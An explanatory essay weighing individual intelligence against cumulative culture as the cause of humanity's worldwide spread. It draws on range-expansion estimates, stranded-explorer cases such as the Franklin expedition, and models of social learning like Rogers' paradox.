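# Whether human ecological dominance came from individual intelligence or cumulative culture

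## What is the dispute about?

Humans live in deserts, rainforests, high mountains and the Arctic, and no other land mammal occupies as much of the Earth. Researchers disagree about why. Some credit individual reasoning, arguing that a person who understands cause and effect can devise a way to live almost anywhere. Others think nobody is clever enough for that, and credit the knowledge, tools and institutions that earlier generations built up and later ones learned by copying. Many researchers think that individual reasoning and accumulated culture depended on each other, but disagree about which contributed more.

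The question belongs to anthropology and psychology, but it has also entered the debate on advanced AI, where a common argument is that humans rule because they are smarter, so something smarter would rule humans. *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (2026), a paper on artificial general intelligence (AI with abilities as broad as a person's), notes that people usually credit general intelligence with all of humanity's achievements, from settling every continent to domesticating hundreds of species. If culture deserves much of the credit, the argument's conclusion is less secure. The AI researcher Katja Grace has pressed this objection.

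The same paper counts cumulative cultural learning as part of general intelligence, along with abstract thought, causal reasoning, language and flexible problem-solving. Under that definition the two schools would have nothing to disagree about, so the dispute needs narrower terms. *Individual intelligence* means what one mind can work out for itself. Tooby and DeVore (1987), in *The Reconstruction of Hominid Behavioral Evolution*, describe its core as the ability to form cause-and-effect models of the world and use them to predict the results of actions. *Social learning* means acquiring behaviour or knowledge from others by watching, copying or being taught. *Cumulative culture* is the knowledge and practices that people build up by improving what they learned and passing it on, over enough generations that no individual could have invented the result alone. "Culture" by itself is broader.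 The anthropologists Peter Richerson and Robert Boyd, quoted in *Trust and Cooperation*, define it as any information that people acquire from others of their species and that can affect their behaviour.

### How far and how fast humans spread

Ecological dominance, a species' control over land, energy and the fate of other species, has no single agreed measure. Insects and bacteria far outnumber humans, but energy use gives a different result. *Scaling the human niche* (2025) compares human energy use per person with the metabolic rates of mammals of all sizes, and traces how that use has grown over the last 12,000 years. Geographic range is perhaps the most useful measure here, because biologists have range maps for thousands of species and because a population that persists in a place must have solved the problems of living there.

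Humans solved those problems quickly. According to *The cultural niche* (Boyd, Richerson and Henrich, 2011), people left Africa between 60,000 and 50,000 years ago. They reached Australia by 45,000 years ago, the latitude of Moscow by 40,000, the Arctic Ocean by 30,000, and nearly the southern tip of South America by 13,000. They had started as tropical foragers, but on the steppe of northern Eurasia they faced unfamiliar prey, high winds and months at −20 °C.

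Charles Perreault, an evolutionary anthropologist at Arizona State University, has estimated that speed. For *Cultural evolution accelerated human range expansion* (2026), he collected range maps for nearly 6,000 species of land mammal and grouped the species into genera, families and orders, to compare humans with whole branches of the mammal family tree as well as with single species. Humans occupy about 51 million square miles (132 million square kilometres), according to Arizona State University's *How humans took over the planet*, which is nearly all the land outside Antarctica. The grey wolf has the next largest range, which is half as large.

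Perreault then asked how much evolution a mammal lineage, meaning a group with a common ancestor, typically goes through before its range grows as large as the human one. He used three yardsticks for the amount of evolution:

- **Age of the lineage.** An older lineage has had more time to change and to spread.
- **Number of species.** Mammals that adapt genetically to many different places tend to split into separate species along the way.
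- **Spread of body sizes.** Size goes with a way of life. A shrew and an elephant eat different food, lose heat at different rates and fear different enemies, so a lineage with a wide spread of sizes has usually taken up many ways of living.

He modelled how range size relates to each measure across the mammals, and estimated that a range as large as ours would normally require about 88 million years, some 2,200 species and enormous differences in body size. Humans did it as one species in roughly 300,000 years, about 300 times faster. All eight billion living people together are also less genetically diverse than individual populations of chimpanzees, according to Scientific American's report on the work, *Humans conquered the planet 300 times faster than genetic evolution can explain*.

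The figure of 88 million years is rough, because it describes a typical lineage and because older lineages have had more time to reach distant places as well as to adapt to them. But a factor of 300 is too large for this imprecision to explain. Humans spread across the planet too quickly to have done it by adapting genetically to one habitat after another, as other mammals do.

Perreault's explanation is culture. He points to clothing, shelter, hunting methods, food processing and cooperative norms, all of which can spread from person to person without a genetic mutation. He also compared the ranges of mammal species with the territories of cultural groups, and concluded that humans are a generalist species made up of specialist groups. For example, Kalahari hunter-gatherers and the Inuit of Greenland might not survive long in each other's environments.

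But the calculation measures a gap between humans and ordinary mammals, and range maps cannot show what caused it. If humans had spread at the same speed by each using their own intelligence to work out from scratch how to live in a new place, the result would still have been 88 million years. Alex Mesoudi, who studies cultural evolution at the University of Exeter and took no part in the study, told Scientific American that culture was probably a key to human success, but that the real cause could be social cooperation, language, individual intellect or some combination. Each of these explanations has advocates. *The origins of human cumulative culture* gives a large role to the wide social networks of early *Homo sapiens*, which moved people, genes and ideas between groups. *An Unstoppable Species?* introduces a book-length case for a set of older survival skills, including precise hands,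 endurance walking and speech. The explanations also overlap, since Perreault counts cooperative norms as part of culture.

In *The Pace of Cultural Evolution*, Perreault (2012) compared rates of change in human technologies with rates of change in animal bodies. Both rates look faster over short intervals than over long ones, which exaggerates technology's lead because its record is mostly recent. After correcting for this, he still found that technology changes faster, even when he allowed for differences in generation time. Tools can therefore adapt faster than bodies, but these rates do not establish whether tools change because clever people redesign them or because many people copy and tinker with them.

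Genes are still part of the explanation, because some inherited ability that chimpanzees lack must have let humans live in new habitats without slowly adapting their bodies to each one. The two schools disagree about what that ability is for.

### The cognitive niche

A niche is an organism's role in an ecosystem, and Tooby and DeVore coined the term "cognitive niche" for the human one. They argue that almost everything an animal eats, apart from fruit, is part of another organism that benefits from keeping it, so plants evolve poisons and animals evolve speed, armour or burrows. These defences depend on genes and cannot change within a lifetime. A human hunter or gatherer, however, can build a mental model of the situation and devise a sequence of actions that the prey's ancestors never faced, which Tooby and DeVore call a "surprise" attack. The prey can evolve a defence only over many generations,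 and by then humans have devised new attacks.

Working out how the local environment functions gives humans access to many foods: burrowing animals, buried tubers, nuts, bone marrow, shellfish, plants that are toxic until soaked or cooked, and fast animals that can be caught only by ambush. This ability would explain the extinctions that occurred after humans entered new habitats. It would also explain the wide human range, because it does not depend on any particular environment. Later writers in this school, among them Leda Cosmides and Tooby, distinguish the "dedicated" intelligence of other animals, which suits a fixed set of problems, from the "improvisational" intelligence that lets humans solve new ones.

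The psychologist Steven Pinker states the hypothesis most fully in *The cognitive niche* (2010). He argues that causal reasoning, cooperation between non-relatives and grammatical language evolved together because each makes the others more valuable. For example, know-how is worth more to people who can trade it, and they keep it after sharing it. On this account, people reason with "intuitive theories" of objects, living things and other minds. They devise tactics as situations arise and refine them through feedback within their own lifetimes.

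Pinker's main illustration is an armadillo hunt among the Yanomamö of the Amazon, described by the anthropologist Napoleon Chagnon. The hunters recognise an active burrow by a cloud of insects at its mouth. They smoke it with crusts from old termite nests, which burn slowly and give off heavy smoke, then seal the other exits where smoke leaks out and listen at the ground for movement. On one occasion they dug several holes and found nothing. One man then knotted the end of a vine and twirled it down the burrow while the others listened for the knot. They dug where they heard it and found the animal. Pinker remarks that the hunters had inherited some of this reasoning and improvised some. Both schools can accept that description, but Chagnon's account does not establish which parts were which, or whether the man with the vine invented the trick or had seen someone else do it.

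Pinker's account allows for plenty of learning from others, and so did that of Tooby and DeVore, who called culture the social dimension of the cognitive niche. In their view, culture spreads the products of reasoning and makes them easier to acquire. But Pinker rejects the idea that cultural evolution, as a process in its own right beyond "what we call 'history'", has a primary role in explaining how the human mind evolved.

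### The cultural niche

A year later, in the same journal, Boyd, Richerson and the anthropologist Joseph Henrich replied that this gets the order of importance wrong. They grant that the average human is probably better than the average chimpanzee at planning, causal reasoning and guessing what others think. But they argue that even the simplest foraging societies depend on so many tools, so much local knowledge and such intricate social arrangements that "none of us is nearly smart enough" to acquire it all alone, even for a single habitat. In their view, people manage because they inherit the solutions, and the decisive human ability is learning accurately from others, which lets small improvements accumulate.

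They add an argument from other animals. Chimpanzees solve problems that baffle monkeys, and monkeys are far cleverer than opossums, but greater cleverness has not given any of these animals a range like that of humans. They argue that humans differ sharply from even their closest relatives in the capacity to learn from others. This argument is suggestive but not decisive. Tooby and DeVore also believe in a sharp break, though in causal reasoning, and they call human models of the world unparalleled. If reasoning greatly widens a species' range only above some threshold, we would expect monkeys and chimpanzees to have modest ranges.

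Intelligence also matters in the cultural account. In *The human life history is adapted to exploit the adaptive advantages of culture*, Richerson and Boyd treat learning, creativity and selective imitation as forces that drive cultural evolution. Individuals produce variations and do some of the selecting, while the population retains practices over time. Fairly weak intelligence can produce adaptations well beyond what any single genius could invent if a whole population applies it to inventing and choosing practices generation after generation.

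### What each side expects people to know about their tools

Both sides accept that people reason and copy each other. According to Boyd and colleagues, the two sides differ in how they expect people to acquire and understand what they use. If the cognitive niche is the better description, a tool works well because somebody understood why its design beats the alternatives and passed on that reasoning with the tool, so that others gained the same understanding without having to investigate for themselves. If the cultural niche is the better description, a tool can work well even if none of its users can explain why, because useful details have accumulated over generations and people copy the whole design.

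A hunter's bow may have a web of sinew lashed along its back. The cognitive-niche hypothesis implies that the hunter, or at least the camp's best bowyer, can explain what the sinew does and predict roughly how the bow would behave without it. Boyd and colleagues would not be surprised if people could say only that this is how one makes a bow. They expect learners to copy the local practice first and to experiment occasionally, mostly with small changes. They also expect people sometimes to follow custom even when their own experience suggests otherwise.

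The cultural side defined both halves of this contrast, which matters because Pinker's theory does not require every user of a tool to understand how it works. He writes that people acquire tools "both by individual discovery and learning from others", so his theory allows for a camp where one bowyer understands bows and thirty hunters copy the bowyer. Ignorance among ordinary users is therefore weak evidence against the cognitive niche. Boyd and colleagues make the stronger claim that even the experts lack a detailed causal understanding of the techniques that keep them alive.

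Pinker suggests searching the human genome for signs of past selection on genes that affect intelligence, language and sociality. Boyd and colleagues would also expect to find such signs, because they argue that a growing stock of valuable knowledge would have favoured bigger brains to acquire, store and retrieve it. The signs would therefore count only against the view that culture alone produced the human mind, which Boyd and colleagues do not hold.

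A more direct way to separate the hypotheses would be to test how well people survive with their intelligence but without inherited knowledge. Doing this deliberately would be unethical, but explorers have sometimes ended up in similar conditions. In the 1840s, Sir John Franklin's crews starved in a part of the Arctic where Inuit families made a living.

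## Can capable people survive in a strange land without local knowledge?

Franklin left England in May 1845 with two ships, HMS *Erebus* and HMS *Terror*, to find a sea route around the north of America. He had a large library, supplies for three years and a company of 129 after a few men turned back at Greenland. Three men died during the first winter, at Beechey Island. In September 1846 the sea froze around the ships off King William Island, and the ice did not break up the following summer. By April 1848 Franklin and 23 others were dead, and the remaining 105 set out on foot for the mainland, dragging boats on sledges. According to *Finding the dead* (Stenton 2018), their planned route was about 400 km long. Nobody completed it, and searchers have found remains at 35 places along the way. *Cannibalism*, a forensic review, describes cuts and signs of boiling on the bones, which indicate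 that some of the men ate their dead.

The Netsilik, an Inuit people, had lived on and around King William Island for almost a thousand years. Boyd and colleagues therefore treat the disaster as a natural experiment, in which the sailors had two years to work out the survival knowledge that the Inuit had inherited. In some ways the sailors' task was easier, because most were young and healthy, and they had no children or old people to support, according to an article on Henrich's work by CIFAR, a Canadian research institute.

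### What the Netsilik knew

Winter temperatures on the island average between −25 and −35 °C. The Netsilik and their neighbours, whom anthropologists call the Central Inuit, dressed in caribou skins because caribou hairs are full of air and insulate better than seal or bear fur. They took the skins in autumn, when the fur is the right thickness. Women sewed the skins into bell-shaped parkas that trapped heat but let moisture escape when the wearer threw back the hood. For boots they used a double stitch and a bone needle that made holes narrower than the thread, which kept the seams watertight.

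In winter the Central Inuit lived on the sea ice in domed snow houses about 3 m high. The entrance tunnel was lower than the main room to reduce heat loss, and skins hung inside the walls, so the air could reach 10 to 20 °C while the snow stayed near freezing. There were no trees for firewood, so people burned seal fat in a carved soapstone lamp with a moss wick for heat, light, cooking and melting ice to drink.

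The fat and most of the winter food came from seals, which keep several breathing holes open in the ice. Hunters worked in teams to watch as many holes as possible, and chose places where snow muffled their footsteps. A hunter would open a hole, smell it to check that a seal still used it, and feel the shape of the chamber below with a curved piece of antler. Then he covered most of the hole again, placed a bit of down over the remaining gap and stood still, sometimes for hours. When the down moved, he drove in a harpoon with a detachable head on a line and held on until the seal tired.

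To hunt caribou in late summer and autumn, the Inuit needed a bow powerful enough to kill at a distance, but they had only driftwood, horn and antler to make it from. Bending a bow compresses the side nearest the archer and stretches the far side, and these materials withstand compression better than stretching. The Inuit therefore added a web of sinew to the far side to resist the stretching. Bow makers elsewhere glued the sinew on, but the Inuit lashed it, probably because no glue they had would hold in the damp cold.

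These techniques are harder to discover because they depend on one another, so solving one problem alone brings little benefit. A sailor who guessed how to hunt at a breathing hole would still have frozen without the right clothes, and people in a snow house would have no drinking water without a lamp to melt snow. Boyd, in *Culture*, estimates that a manual for Inuit technology alone would fill thousands of pages, and thinks that two years was too short for the British to learn this much by themselves.

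The Norwegian explorer Roald Amundsen reached King William Island in 1903 and spent two winters there. He sought out the Netsilik and learned from them to make skin clothing, hunt seals and drive dog sledges. His crew survived both winters, and he went on to complete the first voyage through the Northwest Passage. The comparison is imperfect, because Amundsen had only a handful of men and wintered on the island itself. Still, his experience indicates that European adults with teachers could learn these skills within two years, even if they could not have invented them.

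### Deaths in Australia

Robert Burke and William Wills were the first Europeans to cross Australia from south to north, but in 1861 they became stranded on the way back. Their last camel had died beside Cooper's Creek, and they and their companion John King could not carry enough water to cross the desert to the nearest police post. According to *The Secret of Our Success*, Henrich's (2016) lecture on his book of that name, the men could not fish or hunt, and lived on fish from the local Yandruwandha people and on nardoo.

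Nardoo is a fern, and the Yandruwandha made cakes from its ground spore cases. It contains an enzyme that destroys vitamin B1, so people who live on it without preparing it properly can waste away even if they eat plenty. The explorers made their own nardoo meal after watching the Yandruwandha. Chudek, Muthukrishna and Henrich (2015), in *Cultural Evolution*, attribute the deaths of Burke and Wills to their ignorance of how local people removed the poison from plants. *The Secret of Our Success: A Review* (2018) credits King's survival to the contact he made with Aboriginal people.

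This case isolates the effect of missing knowledge better than Franklin's does, because the explorers had the right plant and had seen people use it. Their error was hard to notice from experience because the harm came slowly and hungry men in a desert have many other reasons to feel weak.

Chudek and colleagues add a case from a more hospitable place. In 1822 Alexander Pearce and seven other convicts escaped from a prison camp in Tasmania with a steel axe, and spent three months in green forest where Aboriginal people had lived for at least 35,000 years. They fed themselves only by stealing from the local foragers and eating each other. Chudek and colleagues use the case to argue that a harsh climate does not explain these failures. But fugitives are poor test subjects because they have reason to keep moving, and these men had little hope of learning from the local people after robbing them.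 Three months is also a short time to learn how to live in an unfamiliar forest.

### What killed Franklin's men?

Other British crews survived the Arctic without living like the Inuit, which complicates the use of Franklin's expedition as a test. In *Too far from shore*, the archaeologists Park and Stenton compared it with six other Royal Navy Arctic expeditions between 1819 and 1855 that used the same basic technology and strategy. Those crews lost an average of 1.67% of their men a year, and the worst-hit lost 2.97%. The navy as a whole lost 1.38% a year in the 1830s. At the Arctic average or the navy-wide rate, Franklin would have lost five to seven men in three years.

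Park and Stenton found one important difference in where the ships spent the winter. The other expeditions wintered close to shore, as Franklin had been ordered to do, and sent out hunting parties in autumn and spring. Some brought in thousands of pounds of fresh meat and fish. But the *Erebus* and *Terror* became trapped in ice at least 20 km from land. Surveys of the nearest coast have found only one campsite from the expedition, though regular hunting would have left many. By the time the crews abandoned ship, they had gone about 21 months without much fresh food. In a fuller paper, *Use your best endeavours to discover a sheltered and safe harbour* (2019), the two archaeologists call wintering in the pack ice the ultimate cause of the catastrophe.

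They suspect the immediate cause of the deaths on Franklin's expedition was beriberi, a disease caused by a lack of vitamin B1, which breaks down in stored food. It begins with weakness and pain in the legs. In the early twentieth century, poor fishing families in Newfoundland lived through the winter on similar stores, and many had beriberi by late spring, though most recovered once they ate fresh food again. Beriberi would also fit the timing of the expedition's deaths. The crews reported "All well" in May 1847 but began to die in numbers over the next year, and at least 22 of those who left the ships died within 100 km.

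Millar (2025), in *The Royal Navy's preserved meat "scandal"*, supports this explanation with an estimate of what the men ate. The tinned meat was mostly good, but at the full ration it would have run out by about April 1847, so the officers must have cut the ration at some point. Full rations of tinned and salted meat would have supplied about 0.94 mg of vitamin B1 a day, just under the 1 mg that British guidelines now recommend for men. A cut of one third would have left 0.63 mg. These figures are rough because Millar had to use data for modern cooked and cured meat in place of the expedition's stores, and other foods may have supplied some of the vitamin.

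Lead poisoning, once a prominent explanation, now looks unlikely to have been decisive. Swanston, Varney and colleagues (2018), in *Franklin expedition lead exposure*, used X-rays to map the lead inside sailors' bones. If the men had absorbed a lot of lead during the voyage, those who died on King William Island should have had more than those who died in the first winter, but the pattern was similar in both groups. Their lead levels were also not unusually high compared with those of sailors from a naval cemetery in Antigua. The sample was only 14 bones, two of them from Antigua. Scurvy is harder to rule out. The skeletons show no sign of it, but Swanston and colleagues note that past scurvy shows in bone only if the person recovers enough to form new bone.

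This weakens the claim that the sailors had two years to learn to live off the land. They spent most of that time aboard ship, eating stored food and waiting for the ice to open. When they left in April, many were probably too ill to walk far, and although they had guns and plenty of ammunition, there was little to shoot. Ringed seals lived under the ice around the ships, but Park and Stenton think the sailors lacked the skill to hunt them at their breathing holes. Inuit skill might therefore have saved them even where they were stuck. Franklin's men fared worse than other British crews because of where their ships were, and their lack of local knowledge helps explain why they also fared worse than the Netsilik.

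The other British crews also relied on their own culture rather than raw intelligence. They brought ships, tinned meat, lemon juice against scurvy, and rules for sharing out game. This culture served them well as long as they stayed near land and could sail home.

King William Island also may not have had enough food for 105 more people. *Book Review* (2019), on the blog Slate Star Codex, describes lost explorers starving "in the middle of endless plenty". Boyd and colleagues call the island rich in animals and note that its main harbour's name means "lots of fat". But they also say that the Central Inuit lived in small groups, in a habitat that was unproductive even by Arctic standards. A large party might have gone hungry there even with Netsilik skills, especially if it stayed together.

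If the men could have learned from the Inuit but were too proud to try, their deaths would be evidence of prejudice more than of the limits of intelligence. Cavell (2009), in *Going native in the north*, questions the common assumption that they were too proud, and notes that nobody has found detailed records from the expedition, so there is no direct evidence either way. Prejudice cannot explain every failure of this kind, since one group of Inuit in Greenland went some forty years without kayaks after losing the people who knew how to build them.

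### Outsiders who survived

In 1743, four Russian hunters became stranded on Svalbard, an Arctic archipelago north of Norway. When a ship found them six years later, three were still alive. They had come ashore with one musket, a dozen charges of powder, an axe and a few other supplies. Once the powder ran out, they made spears with iron from driftwood, and later a bow strung with bear sinew. They lived on reindeer, foxes and polar bears. The story comes from Pierre Louis Le Roy, a scholar in St Petersburg who interviewed survivors.

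The four men on Svalbard are the best case for improvisation, and the cultural school should take it seriously. They had no local people to learn from, because Svalbard had no native population. But they were Pomors, Russians from the White Sea coast, whose people already made hunting voyages to Svalbard. They knew how to hunt in the cold, and they moved into a hut that earlier Russians had built. They also ate raw meat and drank warm reindeer blood to ward off scurvy, and the one man who died could not bear to drink the blood. They had inherited much of what they needed and had to invent only the rest. They also had only four people to support, on an island with game.

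Other crews survived by borrowing a single piece of knowledge. Jacques Cartier's men fell ill with scurvy near what is now Quebec in the winter of 1535–36. *Arginine, scurvy and Cartier's "tree of life"* discusses their recovery after local Iroquoians showed them how to make a remedy from a tree. They had a ship and stores, so they needed to learn only the cure, not the whole Iroquoian way of life.

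### How much can the cases prove?

The best-known lost explorers are the ones who died, because disasters make better stories than uneventful winters. OpenEvo's *Lost explorers*, a teaching page based on Henrich's book, presents expeditions that ended in death, while the six naval expeditions that came home with few losses are known mainly to specialists. Nobody has listed every party that became stranded and counted how many lived. Looking only at the dead can mislead. *Skeletons in the permafrost* found signs of scurvy in 18 of 19 European whalers buried on Svalbard, but we can't tell from the graves how many of their shipmates stayed healthy.

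Comparing the explorers with local people is also uneven. The explorers had to adapt within a year or two, whereas the spread from Africa to the Arctic Ocean took some 20,000 years. At each stage, people could start with clothes and weapons that already worked somewhere slightly warmer, and groups that failed left no descendants to observe. A supporter of the cognitive niche could reasonably reply that clever people can adapt to anything if they move gradually. But this reply also depends on cumulative culture, because a gradual advance works only if each generation keeps what the last one learned.

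Even with these reservations, the cases are strong evidence that a group of intelligent adults can't work out from scratch how to live by foraging in a year or two. Only very large errors in the sample would overturn that conclusion, and the amount of Inuit know-how also supports it. But the cases are weaker evidence against Pinker's theory, which gives learning from others an important part, than against the popular belief that people conquered the Earth by being clever.

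These stories are also poor evidence about how far greater intelligence could make up for missing knowledge. Everyone in them had an ordinary human mind, so the comparisons show what happens when knowledge varies and intelligence stays about the same. A much more capable mind might have inferred from a few observations how seals use their holes, or suspected the nardoo sooner. It would still have needed hides, needles and enough healthy days to test its ideas. We can't estimate from expeditions of ordinary people how many failed attempts it could have skipped.

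## How can copying others make a population more capable?

The Netsilik inherited the knowledge that Franklin's men lacked, but somebody had to discover it first. Copying only reproduces what another person already does, so if everyone in a population only copied, nobody would discover anything new, and their habits would stop working when conditions changed.

Copying may make a population more capable by saving effort. A few people do the hard work of finding out which plants are safe to eat, and everybody else learns it easily from them. Barrett, Cosmides and Tooby, who defend the cognitive niche, argue that copying spreads the work of a discovery over many people and generations. But in 1988 the anthropologist Alan Rogers published a simple model in which this saving leaves the population no better off.

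### Rogers' paradox

In Rogers' model, each person either learns alone or imitates, and children inherit their parents' way of learning. Learning alone takes effort that imitators avoid, but imitators copy a random member of the previous generation, whose behaviour may no longer work because the environment sometimes changes. People who do better have more children, so the more successful way of learning spreads.

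According to *Rogers' Paradox*, a chapter of an online textbook, the environment in the original version flips between two states, so outdated behaviour can become correct again by luck. Later versions and the example below avoid this by making every change lead to a new state.

Suppose that correct behaviour gives a benefit of 10, that learning alone always succeeds but reduces the benefit by 4, and that the environment changes with probability 0.1 in each generation. A person who learns alone gets 10 − 4 = 6. If everybody else learns alone, the first imitator copies someone who was right, and the behaviour still works 90% of the time. The imitator gets 9 on average, so imitation spreads.

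As it spreads, imitators increasingly copy other imitators, whose behaviour may go back many generations. The longer the chain, the more likely it is that the environment has changed since anyone last checked. If *s* is the share of imitators and *r* is the share of the whole population that is right, then on average *r* settles where

*r* = (1 − *s*) + *s* × 0.9 × *r*

The first term represents the people who learn alone, who are always right. The second represents imitators who copied someone who was right, in a generation when nothing changed. Imitation stops spreading when its payoff, 10 × 0.9 × *r*, falls to the 6 that people get by learning alone. This happens when *r* is two thirds and *s* is therefore five sixths, or about 83%. Imitators are then right 60% of the time, and the average payoff is 6, the same as before anybody imitated.

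The equations come from *Model 18*, a tutorial by Mesoudi, and they also give the payoffs at other shares of imitators:

| Share of imitators | How often imitators are right | Imitator's payoff | Population average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A single imitator | 90% | 9.0 | 6.0 |
| 50% | 82% | 8.2 | 7.1 |
| 83% | 60% | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| 95% | 31% | 3.1 | 3.2 |

The population would be better off if imitation stopped spreading once half its members imitated. But an imitator still does better then than someone who learns alone, so imitation keeps spreading until the population's gain is gone. Boyd and colleagues compare this to free riding, because imitators use information that others worked to gather and add none of their own. Researchers call the result a paradox because people usually credit culture with the success of the species.

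The result depends on how often the environment changes. If it never changed, imitators would take over and everyone would get 10. If it changed in more than 40% of generations, even the first imitator would get less than 6, and imitation would never spread. Real changes are also less damaging than those in the model, since, as Mesoudi notes, they rarely make everything people know useless at once.

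Still, Boyd and colleagues report that the basic result holds in more realistic models. They conclude that copying can raise a population's average payoff only if it helps the population produce more useful knowledge, and they describe three ways it could do this.

Whether copying helps a population can also depend on who lives near whom. Rendell, Fogarty and Laland (2010), in *Rogers' paradox recast and resolved*, simulated learners spread out in space and found circumstances in which even pure copying raised average fitness. Boyd, Richerson and Henrich, in *The cultural evolution of technology*, suggest that this works through kinship. People who learn for themselves benefit their neighbours to their own disadvantage, and natural selection favours this more when the neighbours are relatives. But in *The cultural niche* the same three researchers judged that realistic levels of relatedness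 make no qualitative difference, so kinship is probably a minor part of the answer.

### Learning alone only when it is easy

Each person in Rogers' model learns in only one way, either individually or by copying, but real people can switch between the two. A hunter may happen to see which tracks a wounded polar bear leaves, or how the colour of the ice relates to its strength on a windy day after a thaw, and so learn with little effort something reliable that others would find much harder to work out. An animal that can't copy has to act on whatever evidence it gets. People can rely on their own evidence when it is good and copy others the rest of the time.

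Suppose that learning alone normally reduces a person's payoff by 4, but a fifth of the people in each generation come across a clear clue that lowers this loss to 1. If everyone learned alone, the average payoff would be 6.6. If those with a clue learn alone and the others copy, new information comes from the people who lose least by learning it, and the average rises to about 6.9. This gain lasts because nobody does better by switching. People with a clue get 9 by using it, and people without one get 6.4 by copying, compared with 6 by learning alone.

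In Boyd and colleagues' model of the same idea, people inherit a threshold for how good evidence must be before they trust it over other people's behaviour. Natural selection favours a low threshold if good evidence is common, and culture then matters little. If good evidence is rare, selection favours a high threshold, and most people copy others even when their own weak evidence points the other way. Boyd and colleagues think that many problems of Arctic life were too hard for most individuals to solve alone, and that the second case therefore describes humans better.

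Enquist and colleagues proposed an even simpler strategy called critical social learning. A critical learner copies first, and learns alone only if the copied behaviour fails. In the worked example, a population of critical learners would always end up with the right behaviour and would lose 4 from its payoff only when the environment changed, so its average payoff would be 9.6.

This figure assumes that people can tell immediately, without effort or risk, whether a practice works. Critical learning works best for practices that fail quickly and visibly. The explorers who ate badly prepared nardoo could not tell that their method was failing. *The human life history is adapted to exploit the adaptive advantages* describes the same problem with bitter manioc, a root crop containing cyanide that people remove by leaching and toasting. Over a long time, even amounts of cyanide too small to taste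 do serious harm, so a cook who stopped when the manioc tasted fine could slowly poison the family.

### Keeping small improvements

Copying can also let each generation start where the last one finished. This matters because small improvements are easier to find than large ones. Boyd and colleagues explain why with an argument that the geneticist R. A. Fisher first made about genetic adaptation.

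A bow can vary in its length, width, cross-section, taper and how far its limbs curve away from the archer. We can treat every possible bow as a point in a space with one dimension for each feature. If a bow shoots better the closer it is to the best design, a tiny change in a random direction has almost an even chance of improving it. A large change has to point fairly accurately at the best design, or it will miss or overshoot.

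For a bow with five features, a random change one tenth as big as the distance to the best design helps about 46% of the time. A change equal to that distance helps about 16% of the time, and a change 1.5 times the distance helps only about 4% of the time. Any change more than twice the distance makes the bow worse. Someone who tinkers with a fairly good bow will therefore succeed much more often than someone who tries to reach a good design in a single change.

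Copying preserves the results of this tinkering after the tinkerer dies. The children start from a better bow and can put their effort into improving it further, instead of starting again. In the worked example, a behaviour was either right or wrong, so it could not be improved step by step.

The history of technology has many examples of such gradual change. The axes that Europeans brought to North America in the seventeenth century had a small, rounded back, which made them hard to swing accurately and poor for hammering. Blacksmiths there gradually gave them a heavier, flat back that solved both problems. According to Boyd and colleagues, even this modest change took at least a century to arise and spread.

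People who accept only small improvements can also get stuck on a good design when a better one exists. This doesn't happen in Fisher's model, which has only one best design, so some small change always helps until people reach it. Real tools may have several good designs with worse ones in between, and people may need to combine ideas from different places to reach a better one.

### Copying the successful and combining what they do

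Imitators in Rogers' model copy at random, but real people can choose to copy someone who does well, even without knowing why that person succeeds. This is called success-biased copying. Boyd and colleagues give the example of a hunter whose uncle's bow shoots farther. The uncle's bow is thicker, less tapered, and has a different plait in the sinew. The hunter copies all three features, although only the plait makes a difference. Other people copy other good bows, which have the plait more often than chance would predict, so the plait spreads while the irrelevant features only add noise.

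Copying successful people can speed up recovery after the environment changes. In the worked example, only the 17% who learn alone are right immediately after a change. If imitators in the next generation copy at random and the environment doesn't change again, 31% of the population will be right. If each imitator instead looks at three people and copies the most successful, 52% will be right.

But choosing well does not remove the paradox if copiers never produce anything new. Better imitators would become more common until so few people learned alone that the payoff fell back to 6. Success-biased copying needs a source of new variants, and copiers can create these by combining what they copy from different people. For example, an Inuit hunter might copy the best local bow maker's design but use the sinew plait of the best hunter in the next community. The result could be better than any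 existing bow, even though nobody invented anything.

The ship's rudder probably arose by combining existing technologies. Medieval ships in the Mediterranean steered with oar-like blades on their sides, one of which, from the late thirteenth century, was 18 m long and weighed 11,000 kg. The rudder that hangs on hinges at the stern came from the Baltic. Boyd and colleagues think that shipbuilders there combined the fixed side rudder of Norse trading ships with the iron hinges of castle and cathedral doors. The new rudder was not a clear success at first, because it sat in the turbulent water behind the ship and turned the ship less forcefully. Over the next few centuries, builders made it work well by adding masts, straightening the sternpost and streamlining the hull.

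The three mechanisms need different amounts of intelligence. People who learn selectively must judge the quality of their evidence, and people who tinker must recognise an improvement. A defender of the cognitive niche could accept both as descriptions of how reasoning and culture work together. Copying and recombining is the most radical of the three because, according to Boyd and colleagues, it requires only enough intelligence to tell more successful people from less successful ones. Experimenters have tested whether technology can improve without people understanding it, and Derex (2026), in *Cumulative Culture*, calls it an open question how far cumulative culture depends on causal reasoning.

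### The kayak keel

The history of the West Greenland kayak keel shows several of these processes. Inuit hunters used to paddle hard towards a seal or other sea mammal and throw a harpoon straight over the bow. The kayak's speed added force to the throw, and throwing forward kept the boat from capsizing. Guns did not suit this method because the kayak veered off course before the hunter could pick up the weapon and aim, so hunters could shoot only from land or ice floes.

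According to Boyd and colleagues, a prominent hunter named Jens Reimer began looking for a solution in 1824. He first trailed a line behind his kayak, which did not help. Then he fixed a partly submerged wooden plate to the stern, imitating the rudders on European ships. The plate was noisy and its fastenings tended to break, but several younger hunters copied it anyway, perhaps because Reimer was successful and respected.

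The younger men could not make good plates. Embarrassed by their crude work, they hid the plates below the waterline and found that they could now shoot from their kayaks. Hunters made small improvements over the next 50 years, until the plate became the modern keel.

Reimer reasoned about the problem, and without his reasoning the others would have had nothing to copy. Pinker could fairly cite him as an example of improvisation. But his version did not work very well, and the men who fixed it were trying to avoid embarrassment. Henrich (2009) weighs "heroic genius" against recombination, lucky mistakes and the build-up of small changes, and the keel's history includes all three alternatives. The story's weak point is the younger men's motive, which would have been hard for anyone else to know. If they lowered the plates to make them quieter, then reasoning contributed more to the keel, and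 luck less.

### How people choose whom to copy

People who want to learn from the best first have to identify them. They could watch who succeeds, but success can be hard to see, and a good harvest may be due to luck or good soil rather than skill. When quality is hard to judge, people can follow the majority or copy whoever has prestige, meaning respect that others give freely.

Egozi and Ram (2024), in *Prestige bias in cultural evolutionary dynamics*, cite field research in which people preferred to learn from those who did well at fishing, growing yams, using medicinal plants or hunting. They also describe a tournament between learning strategies in which most winning strategies combined success-biased copying with individual learning. This fits Rogers' model, in which a population still needs people who check things for themselves.

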